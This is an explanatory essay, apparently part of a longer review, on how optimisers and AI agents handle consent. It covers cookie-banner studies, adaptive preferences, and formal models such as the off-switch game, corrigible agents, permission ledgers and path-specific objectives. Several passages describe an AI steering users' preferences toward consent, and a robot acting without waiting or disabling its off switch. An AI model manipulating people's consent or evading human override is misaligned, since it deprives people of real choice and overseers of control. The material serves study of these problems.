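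A patient could also authorise a predictor herself. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they want a chosen surrogate or a predictor to decide for them. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have a predictor draft the directive, which the patient would correct and approve while still competent. Her views might change afterwards, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. In both schemes the doctors would act on her actual consent, so someone has to ask her for it while she can still refuse.

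## What if the optimiser can influence whether people consent?

A predictor accurate enough to forecast B's answer could also show A how her answer would change with the timing and wording of his question. If she would say yes after a good harvest and no after a bad one, A determines her answer by choosing when to ask.

Suppose he has two plans. If he asks B plainly, there is a 30 per cent chance that she says yes. If he first spends some weeks trying to influence her, which leaves him worse off by 1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. He obeys a strict constraint to build the path only if she agrees. If built, the path is worth 6 in total.

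- Asking plainly is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.
- Working on her first is worth 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4.

Suppose an optimiser, A, may build something only if B consents. A will first try to influence B's answer. The constraint stops A from building if B refuses, but it doesn't limit what A does to get B to agree.

A penalty creates the same incentive. Suppose A loses k if he builds after a refusal.

| Protection for B's refusal | Asking plainly | Working on her first | Gain from working on her |
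|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Penalty of 2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 6 or more, or a constraint | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Without a penalty for overriding B's refusal, A builds the path whatever she says, so he has no reason to influence her. The better the objective protects her refusal, the more he gains by preventing it. The ranking from the Footian Procedure avoids this only because it scores "path with consent" and "no path" equally, so A gains nothing from her consent. If the modeller lets the path's benefits break that tie, A again has a reason to influence her.

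A could work on B in several ways. He could threaten her, but her consent would then be invalid. He could hand her a form with "yes" on the front and "no" on the back, or take her on walks until she comes to enjoy company. He could also tell her, truthfully, that walkers would buy eggs from her. If each method carries a penalty of 1 and raises the chance of a yes to 90 per cent, the optimiser is indifferent between them.

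### The brainwashing dictator

Meacham considers a dictator who has brainwashed everyone else into consenting to whatever he does. Consent-discounting utilitarianism lets an agent ignore the losses of people who validly consent, so it seems to permit the dictator to torture them all. The brainwashing was presumably wrong, since nobody had agreed to it, but the torture seems wrong too.

Meacham replies that if people agree only because they are misinformed, incompetent or coerced, their consent isn't valid and the torture is impermissible. If they are informed, competent and uncoerced, he thinks the dictator has convinced them rather than brainwashed them, and it is no longer clear that torturing them is wrong. He finds such a case hard to imagine, but says that the more he adds to make the consent believable, the more plausible it becomes that the torture is permissible.

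This is persuasive about torture, because it is hard to believe that anyone of sound mind would agree to it, but less persuasive about a footpath. Suppose A spends a year inviting B on walks with pleasant people, without mentioning his plan, until she likes company enough to welcome a path. When he asks, she understands what the path involves, is competent and is not being threatened. She meets all three conditions, because they concern her state when she answers, not how she came to be in it. Meacham's ideal approach doesn't help either, since it keeps the relevant parts of her personality as they are, including whatever A has changed.

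One could add a condition about how the person came to consent. The philosopher John Christman has defended such a test for autonomy, which asks whether the person would object to how her attitude developed if she knew about it. B might well object to A's year of walks. But if the influence were thorough enough, it would also change what she objects to.

### Preferences that adapt

Preferences can also change to suit someone else's plans without anybody intending it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shift towards what they can get without their noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

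The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave a real example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala, spent years carrying bricks for less pay than the men and with no prospect of promotion, and didn't regard this as unjust. Nussbaum concluded that satisfied preferences are a poor test of whether an arrangement is just. She proposed judging arrangements by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having control over their own surroundings.

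An optimiser that can model how people's preferences adapt could exploit that adaptation to gain consent. A might arrange for paths across all the fields around B's. Once B has lost the peace she used to enjoy, she may stop wanting it and agree to a path across her own field.

Discounting adapted preferences is also risky because it allows outsiders to dismiss the judgement of anyone who has had few options. The risk is smaller for consent than for welfare. If A decides that B's yes is only an adaptation, he must still stay off her field. The same is true if he decides that her no is an adaptation, because his duty never depended on her having good reasons to refuse. Doubts about adaptation can therefore protect B from her own yes, but they can't justify overriding her no. However, a person whose every yes is doubted loses some of her power to permit things.

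### When the stronger party means well

*Consent across power differentials*, a blog post by the AI researcher Ramana Kumar, asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom one has a great deal of control. The stronger party can manipulate any measure of whether it is respecting those wishes, even inadvertently. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings, so that by choosing the setting, the babysitter also determines much of what the child will "choose".

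The problem doesn't depend on bad intentions. Suppose A wants B to decide, but knows that she says yes to requests in the morning and no to the same requests in the evening. Even if he tries to be neutral, he has to ask at some time, and that time determines her answer. He could avoid selecting her answer by tossing a coin or letting B choose when to talk, though a coin toss wouldn't show which answer was really hers.

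Kumar thinks a single round of questions and answers is too simple a model, because people also need room to change their minds and to notice things they couldn't have anticipated. This makes the right to withdraw especially important between unequal parties, since B can revise in the evening an answer that depended on B's mood that morning. The right gives less protection if A can also influence B in the evening. Kumar suggests that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but doesn't claim to know what form this should take.

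### Evidence from cookie banners

Websites have tested many ways of asking for consent. In the EU, a site needs a visitor's agreement before it stores tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers follow her across sites. She can refuse, but the site designs the request. According to *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), by Tesary Lin and Avner Strulov-Shlain, companies that optimise such designs usually aim to collect as much data as possible.

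In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. Half the pop-ups had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6 per cent let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as accepting it.

To measure the effect of such designs, the researchers then recruited 40 people in the United States, where European pop-ups were less likely to interfere, and gave them a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into their everyday browsing. Each person saw eight designs at least four times each and was told to answer according to their own preferences. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22.0 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website, and by 23.1 points when it was a banner that visitors could ignore. Listing the purposes of the tracking, or the companies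 involved, on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points.

Because the same people saw every design, differences in how much they valued privacy can't explain these results. Participants could still refuse on a second page, yet some felt the pop-up had forced them to accept. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that such people should cope with consent forms better than most.

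In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) reports a much larger experiment she ran with Chiara Farronato and Andrey Fradkin. They also used a browser extension, which showed American users one of six banner designs at random and carried out their choices where it could. Participants first visited websites the researchers had chosen, then browsed as usual for a week.

| | Assigned websites | Ordinary browsing |
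|---|---|---|
| Users who accepted all cookies on a neutral banner | 65% | 61% |
| Fall in rejections when "reject all" needed extra clicks | 17.8 points | 9.4 points |

Reordering the buttons raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out options had little or no effect. People seem to have been avoiding effort more than falling for visual tricks.

The neutral banner suggests that most people consent, but *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), an earlier field study, concluded that fewer than 0.1 per cent of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if notices left tracking off by default and asked about each purpose separately. The two studies had different participants and settings, which must account for some of the gap. Even so, both formats have a claim to be fair, so the answers on the neutral banner can't be assumed to show what people really want.

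Lin also estimates which banner would be best for users, counting both their preferences about tracking and the value of their time. The best banner displays every option clearly and treats closing it as acceptance. It is worth about $0.60 a week more to each user than current American practice, and another $0.20 if users know what closing it does. *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, an earlier version of the study by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, estimated that the best banner for users would lower consent rates by 17 per cent compared with the most common design. A firm that maximises consent therefore chooses a different banner from a planner who maximises welfare.

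The planner's banner doesn't fully respect consent either. In the survey, 52.2 per cent of participants wrongly believed that closing a banner rejects cookies. A visitor who closes it for that reason has tried to refuse, but the website tracks her anyway. Lin's calculation counts such mistakes as a loss, but the convenience to everyone who would have accepted can outweigh it.

### When the law relies on consent

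Consent requirements give many other parties the same incentive as the websites. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, contrasts rules that limit what firms may do with a system she calls "command-and-consent", in which the law mainly regulates how firms ask for consent, and consumers' answers determine what firms may do. She argues that this system shifts the work of gathering information and deciding, and often the liability when things go wrong, from firms to individuals. That work can be substantial: when sites with the pop-ups that Nouwens and colleagues examined described the companies that would receive visitors' data, the descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

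The law professors Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that over the past fifty years American law has come to rely more on consent while confidence in consent has declined. They trace both trends partly to neoliberalism, which extended market arrangements to more areas of life. It also contributed to some of the conditions that make consent doubtful, such as firms knowing far more than their customers and some parties having much less bargaining power than others. Psychologists have also shown that people make mistakes in predictable ways.

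When agreement is necessary but hard to get, relying on consent can lower the quality of that consent. Levinson and Pozen say political polarisation has had this effect on collective decisions by creating pressure to dilute or ignore the standards for valid consent. They don't claim that consent was generally better in the past, when the law treated a woman who married as having agreed to give up most of her legal rights. They also acknowledge knowing of no polling data that would test whether public confidence has fallen.

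They doubt that stricter consent rules will usually be enough to protect vulnerable people unless background conditions change too. A's incentives support this doubt, because a rule that requires B's consent makes that consent more valuable to A. The rule therefore needs to limit how A may obtain it.

### Judging by earlier preferences

A modeller could try to remove A's incentive by judging his plan by what B wanted before A began. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares this with seven other objectives for AI systems that can change their users' preferences. In the paper's model, each possible state of mind has its own reward function, which scores every step, and the system's actions can move a person from one state of mind to another.

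In one of their examples, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he scores an exposure at −100, but after one he becomes a believer and scores each further exposure at +100. If the system goes by his preferences at the time of each exposure, n exposures are worth −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2), so it scores higher by converting him if there are more than two steps.

| The objective uses | What goes wrong |
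|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Preferences at the end | Bob's original objection doesn't count at all |
| Preferences at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Preferences he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him |
| Preferences at each moment, but with no influence on how they develop | Often only inaction is left |
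| Only the immediate reward | Some influence pays at once, as with clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences he might come to have, none of which may rank the plan below inaction | Often only inaction is left |

Optimising for a person's starting preferences can even lead a system to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

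This objective also handles consent badly because it uses B's original preference even after she changes her mind. If B refused the path before A began his walks, her original preference protects her if A later influences her to agree, but it also stops her from changing her mind for good reasons. If she agreed at first and later withdrew, A would carry on building without her consent.

The objective that forbids A from influencing B's preferences at all may be too strict to let him ask for her consent properly. A has to explain the path before B can give informed consent, and the explanation may change what she wants.

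No formula based only on the scores can separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that, with a different story, the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose Bob hates his first opera and loves every later one. His scores could be identical to those in the conspiracy theory example, but few people would say the friend who took him had manipulated him. All eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

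### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are right. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how that part should be and easy to harm it through deliberate interference. Political beliefs are one example, and B's willingness to consent could be another. Their agent ignores any benefit that reaches it through the delicate part.

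In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into a river and earns 10. The modified agent calculates as though the person would stay where he is whatever it did. On that assumption, pushing him achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

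In the field example, A would evaluate both plans using the 30 per cent chance that B would say yes to a plain question. Asking plainly is still worth 1.8, but trying to influence her first is now worth only 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8. He therefore asks plainly, and builds only if she actually agrees.

Somebody still has to specify what a plain question is. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designer trusts, assuming a rule for how the delicate part would develop, or treating that part as fixed. Each requires someone to judge what would count as leaving B alone.

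The method also removes A's reason to inform B. If giving a full explanation lowers his payoff by 0.5, he values asking with an explanation at 1.3 and asking without it at 1.8, because he ignores its effect on her answer. If he misleads her by accident, he has no incentive to correct her before building. The modeller therefore has to include the explanation in what counts as asking, and add a separate requirement that B's consent be valid.

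An agent with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

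### Taking the question away from the optimiser

Another approach is to have someone other than the optimiser ask for consent. Some browsers let a user state her choice about tracking once, then send it to every website she visits, so that no individual site designs the question. Lin estimates that this single choice would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best banner, even if everyone understood the banner. The size of the advantage is uncertain. The May version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), reports that browser controls improve welfare 150 per cent more than banning manipulative designs does, whereas the January figures imply a much larger difference.

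Most of the estimated gain comes from saving time. Users spent about seven seconds on each neutral banner and dealt with about 54 websites a week, and Lin values that time at roughly $4. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that browser settings record people's wishes more accurately. A single setting is also hard to reconcile with European law, which requires consent to be specific to a purpose. Some browser makers also have a conflict of interest because they sell advertising.

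Still, separating the person who asks from the person who benefits weakens the incentive shown in the table of A's plans. If the parish clerk put A's request to B, the clerk's wording would influence B too. But the clerk would gain nothing from a yes, so they would have no reason to choose the wording most likely to get one.

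## How do models of artificial agents handle permission?

Asking B through the parish clerk helps only if A waits for her answer and acts on it. A person may do this out of duty, but an artificial agent will do it only if its designer has given it a reason or a rule. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide one.

Most of their models are versions of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes one choice after another. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability of each new state after each action. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state. A policy says what the agent does in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

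R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. If the only states are "path" and "no path", the reward for building is therefore the same whether B has agreed or refused. The designer has to bring her answer in some other way.

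### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human's permission as evidence of an act's value to her. A robot doesn't know that value. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only goal is to maximise her utility, which is 0 if the robot is switched off.

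Suppose the act is worth 6 to her with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and she knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, because she stops the act if it would harm her.

The robot gains 1 by waiting. In general, if U is the act's value to her, waiting beats the better of the other two options by the smaller of

E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0).

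Here these are 5.4 and 1. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could either help or harm her.

| Chance that the act is harmful | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 1% | 5.84 | 5.94 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the top row, the robot's best alternative to waiting is switching itself off. The gain from waiting disappears as the robot becomes certain, because her answer is useful only if she knows something the robot doesn't.

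If she can make mistakes, the robot may act without waiting for her answer well before it is certain. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e. When the chance of harm is 10 per cent, waiting is worth 5.4(1 − e) − e, which is more than the 4.4 from acting without her only if e is below about 16 per cent. When the chance of harm is 1 per cent, e has to be below 1.7 per cent. A robot with no doubts will act without her if there is any chance that she would wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the child switch it off.

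The human's refusal therefore counts only as information, which is a problem when she refuses for reasons other than her own benefit. Suppose the robot works for B and is sure she would enjoy a path through the middle of her field, but she says no because of the promise to her brother. If the robot's estimate of her utility leaves out the promise, it will treat her refusal as a mistake. If the estimate includes the promise, the robot already knows the path is a bad idea and doesn't need to ask. Her refusal doesn't change what the robot may do in either case.

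A designer could try to keep the robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence supports produces less value, partly because it is worse at choosing which act to propose. They also point out that in their model the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about her utility. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

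*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the original game to cover any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the original results again using machine-learning models that learn the human's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) examines an agent that treats its goal as settled, so that a human override is only interference with it. It also cites a finding by Smitha Milli and co-authors that, when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions to the letter. Obedience can then leave people worse off, as respecting a patient's refusal sometimes does.

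### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that may not suit her computer. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following payoffs.

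| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the average payoff is 1. A user with version 1.0 says no, because the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 says yes, because it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, since the user can then infer from being asked that the code is newer. But in one case out of four, the assistant runs code that fails on her computer, which she would have refused if she had known what the assistant knew.

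Better communication between the assistant and the human doesn't always make the assistant defer more. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always deferring. But Garber and colleagues show that when it can't tell her everything, letting it send more messages can make it defer less. Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when she knows only the first digit of her version number, but sometimes acts without asking when she knows the whole number.

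They also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows can do as well as possible without ever deferring. The proof assumes that the two share payoffs, that the human is rational, that asking questions does not reduce those payoffs, and that there is only one round. Under these assumptions, a surgeon who knew everything a patient knew, including the patient's preferences, would have no reason to ask for consent.

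### A ledger of permissions

The result changes if permission is part of the state. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) surveys assistants that offer help before anyone asks for it. In its framework, an agent can stay silent, ask a question, assist (for example, with a suggestion or a draft) or act. The agent keeps its beliefs about the user separate from a ledger of what she has authorised, which lists the objects, purposes and actions covered and when each permission expires. The ledger can change only through a verified event in which she consents, alters the scope of her consent or revokes it. Signs that she would agree can raise the agent's estimate of her willingness, but they don't count as permission.

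The agent may take an action only if the ledger permits it and the probability of a severe loss is below a set limit. Interrupting a person, questioning her and intruding on her privacy all count against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh them. Tang and colleagues say that no benefit should outweigh a lack of authorisation. When authorisation is unknown, the agent may ask for it but may not act.

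They also give a formula for the value of asking. In its simplest form, a question q is worth

E[V(b′, κ′)] − V(b, κ) − C(q).

Here b stands for the agent's beliefs and κ for the ledger, and b′ and κ′ are their values after the answer. V is the value of acting optimally from then on, and C(q) is the cost of asking. In the off-switch game an answer can change only b, but in this framework it can also change κ, so asking can be valuable even when the agent learns nothing.

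Suppose A's agent is certain that the path is worth 6 and that B would say yes. It can't build without an entry in the ledger, so V is 0 before she answers and 6 after she says yes. If ringing her reduces the value by 0.5, asking is worth 5.5. Without that reduction, the gain from asking in the four rows of the off-switch table would be 3, 5.4, 5.94 and 6, instead of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0. Certainty makes asking more valuable, but it also gives the agent more to gain from influencing the answer.

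The ledger also covers the garbled voicemail. A has no verified yes, so he may not build the path, however likely it is that B agreed. As a result, he will sometimes forgo a path she had permitted.

An agent that follows this model never acts without a recorded authorisation. That guarantee depends on the verification, since a protocol that doesn't check whether B understood the question will record an uninformed yes as permission. Somebody must also decide correctly which actions the ledger permits. Tang and colleagues offer the model as a language for analysing systems and don't assume that existing systems solve it. A record of permission also doesn't ensure that a trained model keeps to it.

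### A life cycle for consent

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, record more of what people agree to. They define consent as an action that removes the consequences of infringing a norm that protects someone's sovereignty, meaning her control over her body, her goods and what she knows. They represent each consent as a list of five items,

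⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩,

where G gives the consent, R receives it, t is the action, g is the goal R has stated, and N is the set of terms they have agreed. The terms normally include an authorisation, which can have conditions for when it starts and ends, and a commitment by R to achieve the stated goal if he goes ahead. B might authorise A to lay a path along the hedge after the harvest and before the end of March, so that he can walk to work. If he wants a different route, or wants the path for lorries, he needs a new consent.

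| State of the consent | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | A and B are discussing terms |
| Deferred | They have failed to agree |
| Active | They have agreed, and the terms apply |
| Unrealised | The permission has expired before A used it |
| Renegotiate | One of them has withdrawn |
| Honoured | A has acted and everyone has kept the terms |
| Violated | Someone has broken a term |

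Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which allegedly broke an Illinois law by storing biometric data from users' photos without their consent. In their reconstruction, the user authorises Facebook to scan a photo in order to suggest a tag. The ban on storing biometric data still applies, because nothing in the agreement lifts it. Facebook would also break the terms if it scanned the photo and suggested no tag. If it never scanned the photo, the permission would eventually expire, so Facebook is not obliged to use it.

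Either party can withdraw while the consent is active, but this protects B less than it seems to. Once A has laid the path and kept the terms, the consent is honoured, which is a final state, and B can no longer withdraw it. To let B stop later crossings, the modeller would have to require separate consent for each one.

An agent in this model finds out who owns what it wants to use, checks for an authorisation and, if there is none, asks for one. If the two can't agree, the prohibition stands, so a refusal works as a constraint and the agent doesn't weigh consent against anything else. The model can detect a breach of the recorded terms, provided that the agent can observe the relevant facts and that every resource has a single owner, which excludes a village common. The five items also leave no place to record whether B agreed under a threat, and the model allows agents to state a goal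 that isn't their real one. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet tested the model in a working system or with users.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps deference inside the objective but gives it priority over the task. "Corrigible" is the AI researcher Nate Soares and his co-authors' term for an agent that accepts correction. Such an agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its off switch, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise gets on with its task. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in order of importance:

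1. waiting for a human's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

He calls the ordering lexicographic, which normally means that a lower item counts only when all the higher ones tie. His weights are finite, but they are far enough apart to have the same effect on the agent's best choice. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10. In the easiest case, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet his conditions. Waiting then scores 43 and acting without approval scores −43, a difference of 86. The most an agent could gain on truth, reversibility and the task together is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits. (Acting without approval also disables the switch, so the second score doesn't favour it.)

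This works for the same reason as a penalty of 1,000 when no project can gain more than 500. But A's penalty depended on whether B had refused, which he might not know, whereas this one depends on whether the agent waited, which is never uncertain. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to go ahead when the chance of a refusal is small. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits, even if the human makes mistakes. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the errors.

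Nayebi's theorem for several rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only agents for whom a reward at the next step counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. It requires the agent's smallest safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the last one multiplied by the limit on the task score). That margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is always more than four times the fourth weight. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, and γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi doesn't draw this conclusion. He suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that also increases the sum of the weights. An agent that plans further ahead might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

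Deference also differs from consent because the overseer may not be the person whose permission is needed. Nayebi's agent defers to whoever oversees it, so if A is the overseer and says yes, it will drive across B's field whether or not B consents. The off-switch game avoids this problem only because the human who answers is also the one whose utility counts. An agent that deals with several people has to identify whose permission each act requires, as Apeiron and colleagues' model does by looking up the owner.

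The order of priorities also matters. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes checking each candidate action against a ranked list of ethical properties. In its illustrative ranking, avoiding serious harm comes above respecting autonomy. If a patient refuses an operation, and leaving her untreated counts as causing serious harm, the program will favour operating. A designer who wants her refusal to prevail can make autonomy a strict rule, which no other priority overrides unless every option breaks a strict rule. Even so, the program relies on someone else to label each action. The paper gives the example of an assistant that steers a user with misleading emotional pressure. If someone labels this as not manipulative, the formally correct decision may still be wrong.

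*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining several of these ideas. Non-Archimedean utilities let one value outrank another completely.

### What reward functions cannot express

Nayebi needs finite weights because a single reward function cannot represent a true lexicographic ordering. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a designer ranks policies by combining several reward functions, a single reward function can reproduce that ranking only if the combination amounts to adding the rewards with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes lexicographic orderings. It also excludes rules that first bring one reward up to a threshold and then maximise another, which is one way to write a constraint against overriding refusals.

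Skalse and Abate require the reward function to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones, because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy. If the designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy picks a definite action in each state, some reward function will always achieve this. But an agent trained on a weighted sum might never override B if it optimised perfectly, and still make the wrong trade-offs when it falls short.

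Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, find that reward functions can also fail to express a plain permission. They let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, and show that no reward function can express some of these sets. One of their examples can be adapted to B's farm. Suppose B lets A cross either her top field or her bottom field on his way to work, but not both on the same morning. He may also go round both. Her permission shouldn't favour any of these three policies, so they should score equally.

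- If crossing only the top field ties with going round both, crossing the top field must earn the same as going round it.
- If crossing only the bottom field ties with going round both, the same is true of the bottom field.
- Crossing both fields therefore ties with the other three policies, although B forbade it.

A small bonus for going round each field would rank the forbidden policy last, but it would also encourage A to use neither permission. It is better to let the state record whether he has already crossed the top field that morning, so that the reward for crossing the bottom one can depend on that record. A ledger does the same for consent in general, by keeping past events in the current state, where the reward function can use them. Abel and colleagues caution that rewards based on an agent's whole history become hard to learn as the history grows.

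Valid consent also seems to require that B could have said no, which a ledger entry doesn't show. Skalse and Abate describe "modal" tasks, which depend on what could have happened as well as what did. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They prove that reward functions typically can't express such tasks.

"She could have said no" looks like a property of this kind, although it concerns B's options and A's response to them, not the agent's own options as in their example. Suppose A asks, B says yes and A builds. The states and actions are the same whether A would have respected a no or ignored it, so the reward is the same too. If B sometimes refuses, a penalty for ignoring her can still give the two policies different average rewards. But if she never refuses, perhaps because she is afraid to, the penalty never applies.

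Nayebi's second score suggests a partial remedy. It uses a model of the world to predict whether the off switch would work if the human pressed it, and treats the answer as a fact about the present state. A designer could similarly reward A's agent for keeping B's gate locked until she opens it. The reward would then depend on her power to stop A, but a working lock doesn't show whether she feels free to use it.

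### Helping people only with their consent

In a 2019 post titled *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, the AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether machines could help people on the basis of their consent instead of by maximising what they value. This approach is appealing because a mistake about a person's values would do less damage if she could refuse the resulting plans.

An assistant of this kind would still have to decide what to propose. Consent gives nobody a reason to act, so the assistant needs to estimate what would be useful to her, and errors in that estimate will affect which plans she gets to consider. It would also have to explain its plans, and if a plan is too complicated for her to follow, her consent isn't informed. Dividing the plan into simple steps may not help, because she could understand and approve every step without seeing their combined effect.

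Asking about each step also soon takes too much of her time. Suppose a project is worth 6 to her and has 1,000 steps, and each question reduces that value by 0.01 because of the time and attention it takes. Asking about every step would reduce it by 10, more than the project is worth. The assistant could ask only about the steps she would probably object to, but for the others it would be relying on a prediction of her consent. Or she could authorise the whole project at the start, which saves time but covers steps she never imagined. And she can give permission only for herself, so if the project needs a path across a neighbour's field, the assistant has to ask the neighbour as well.
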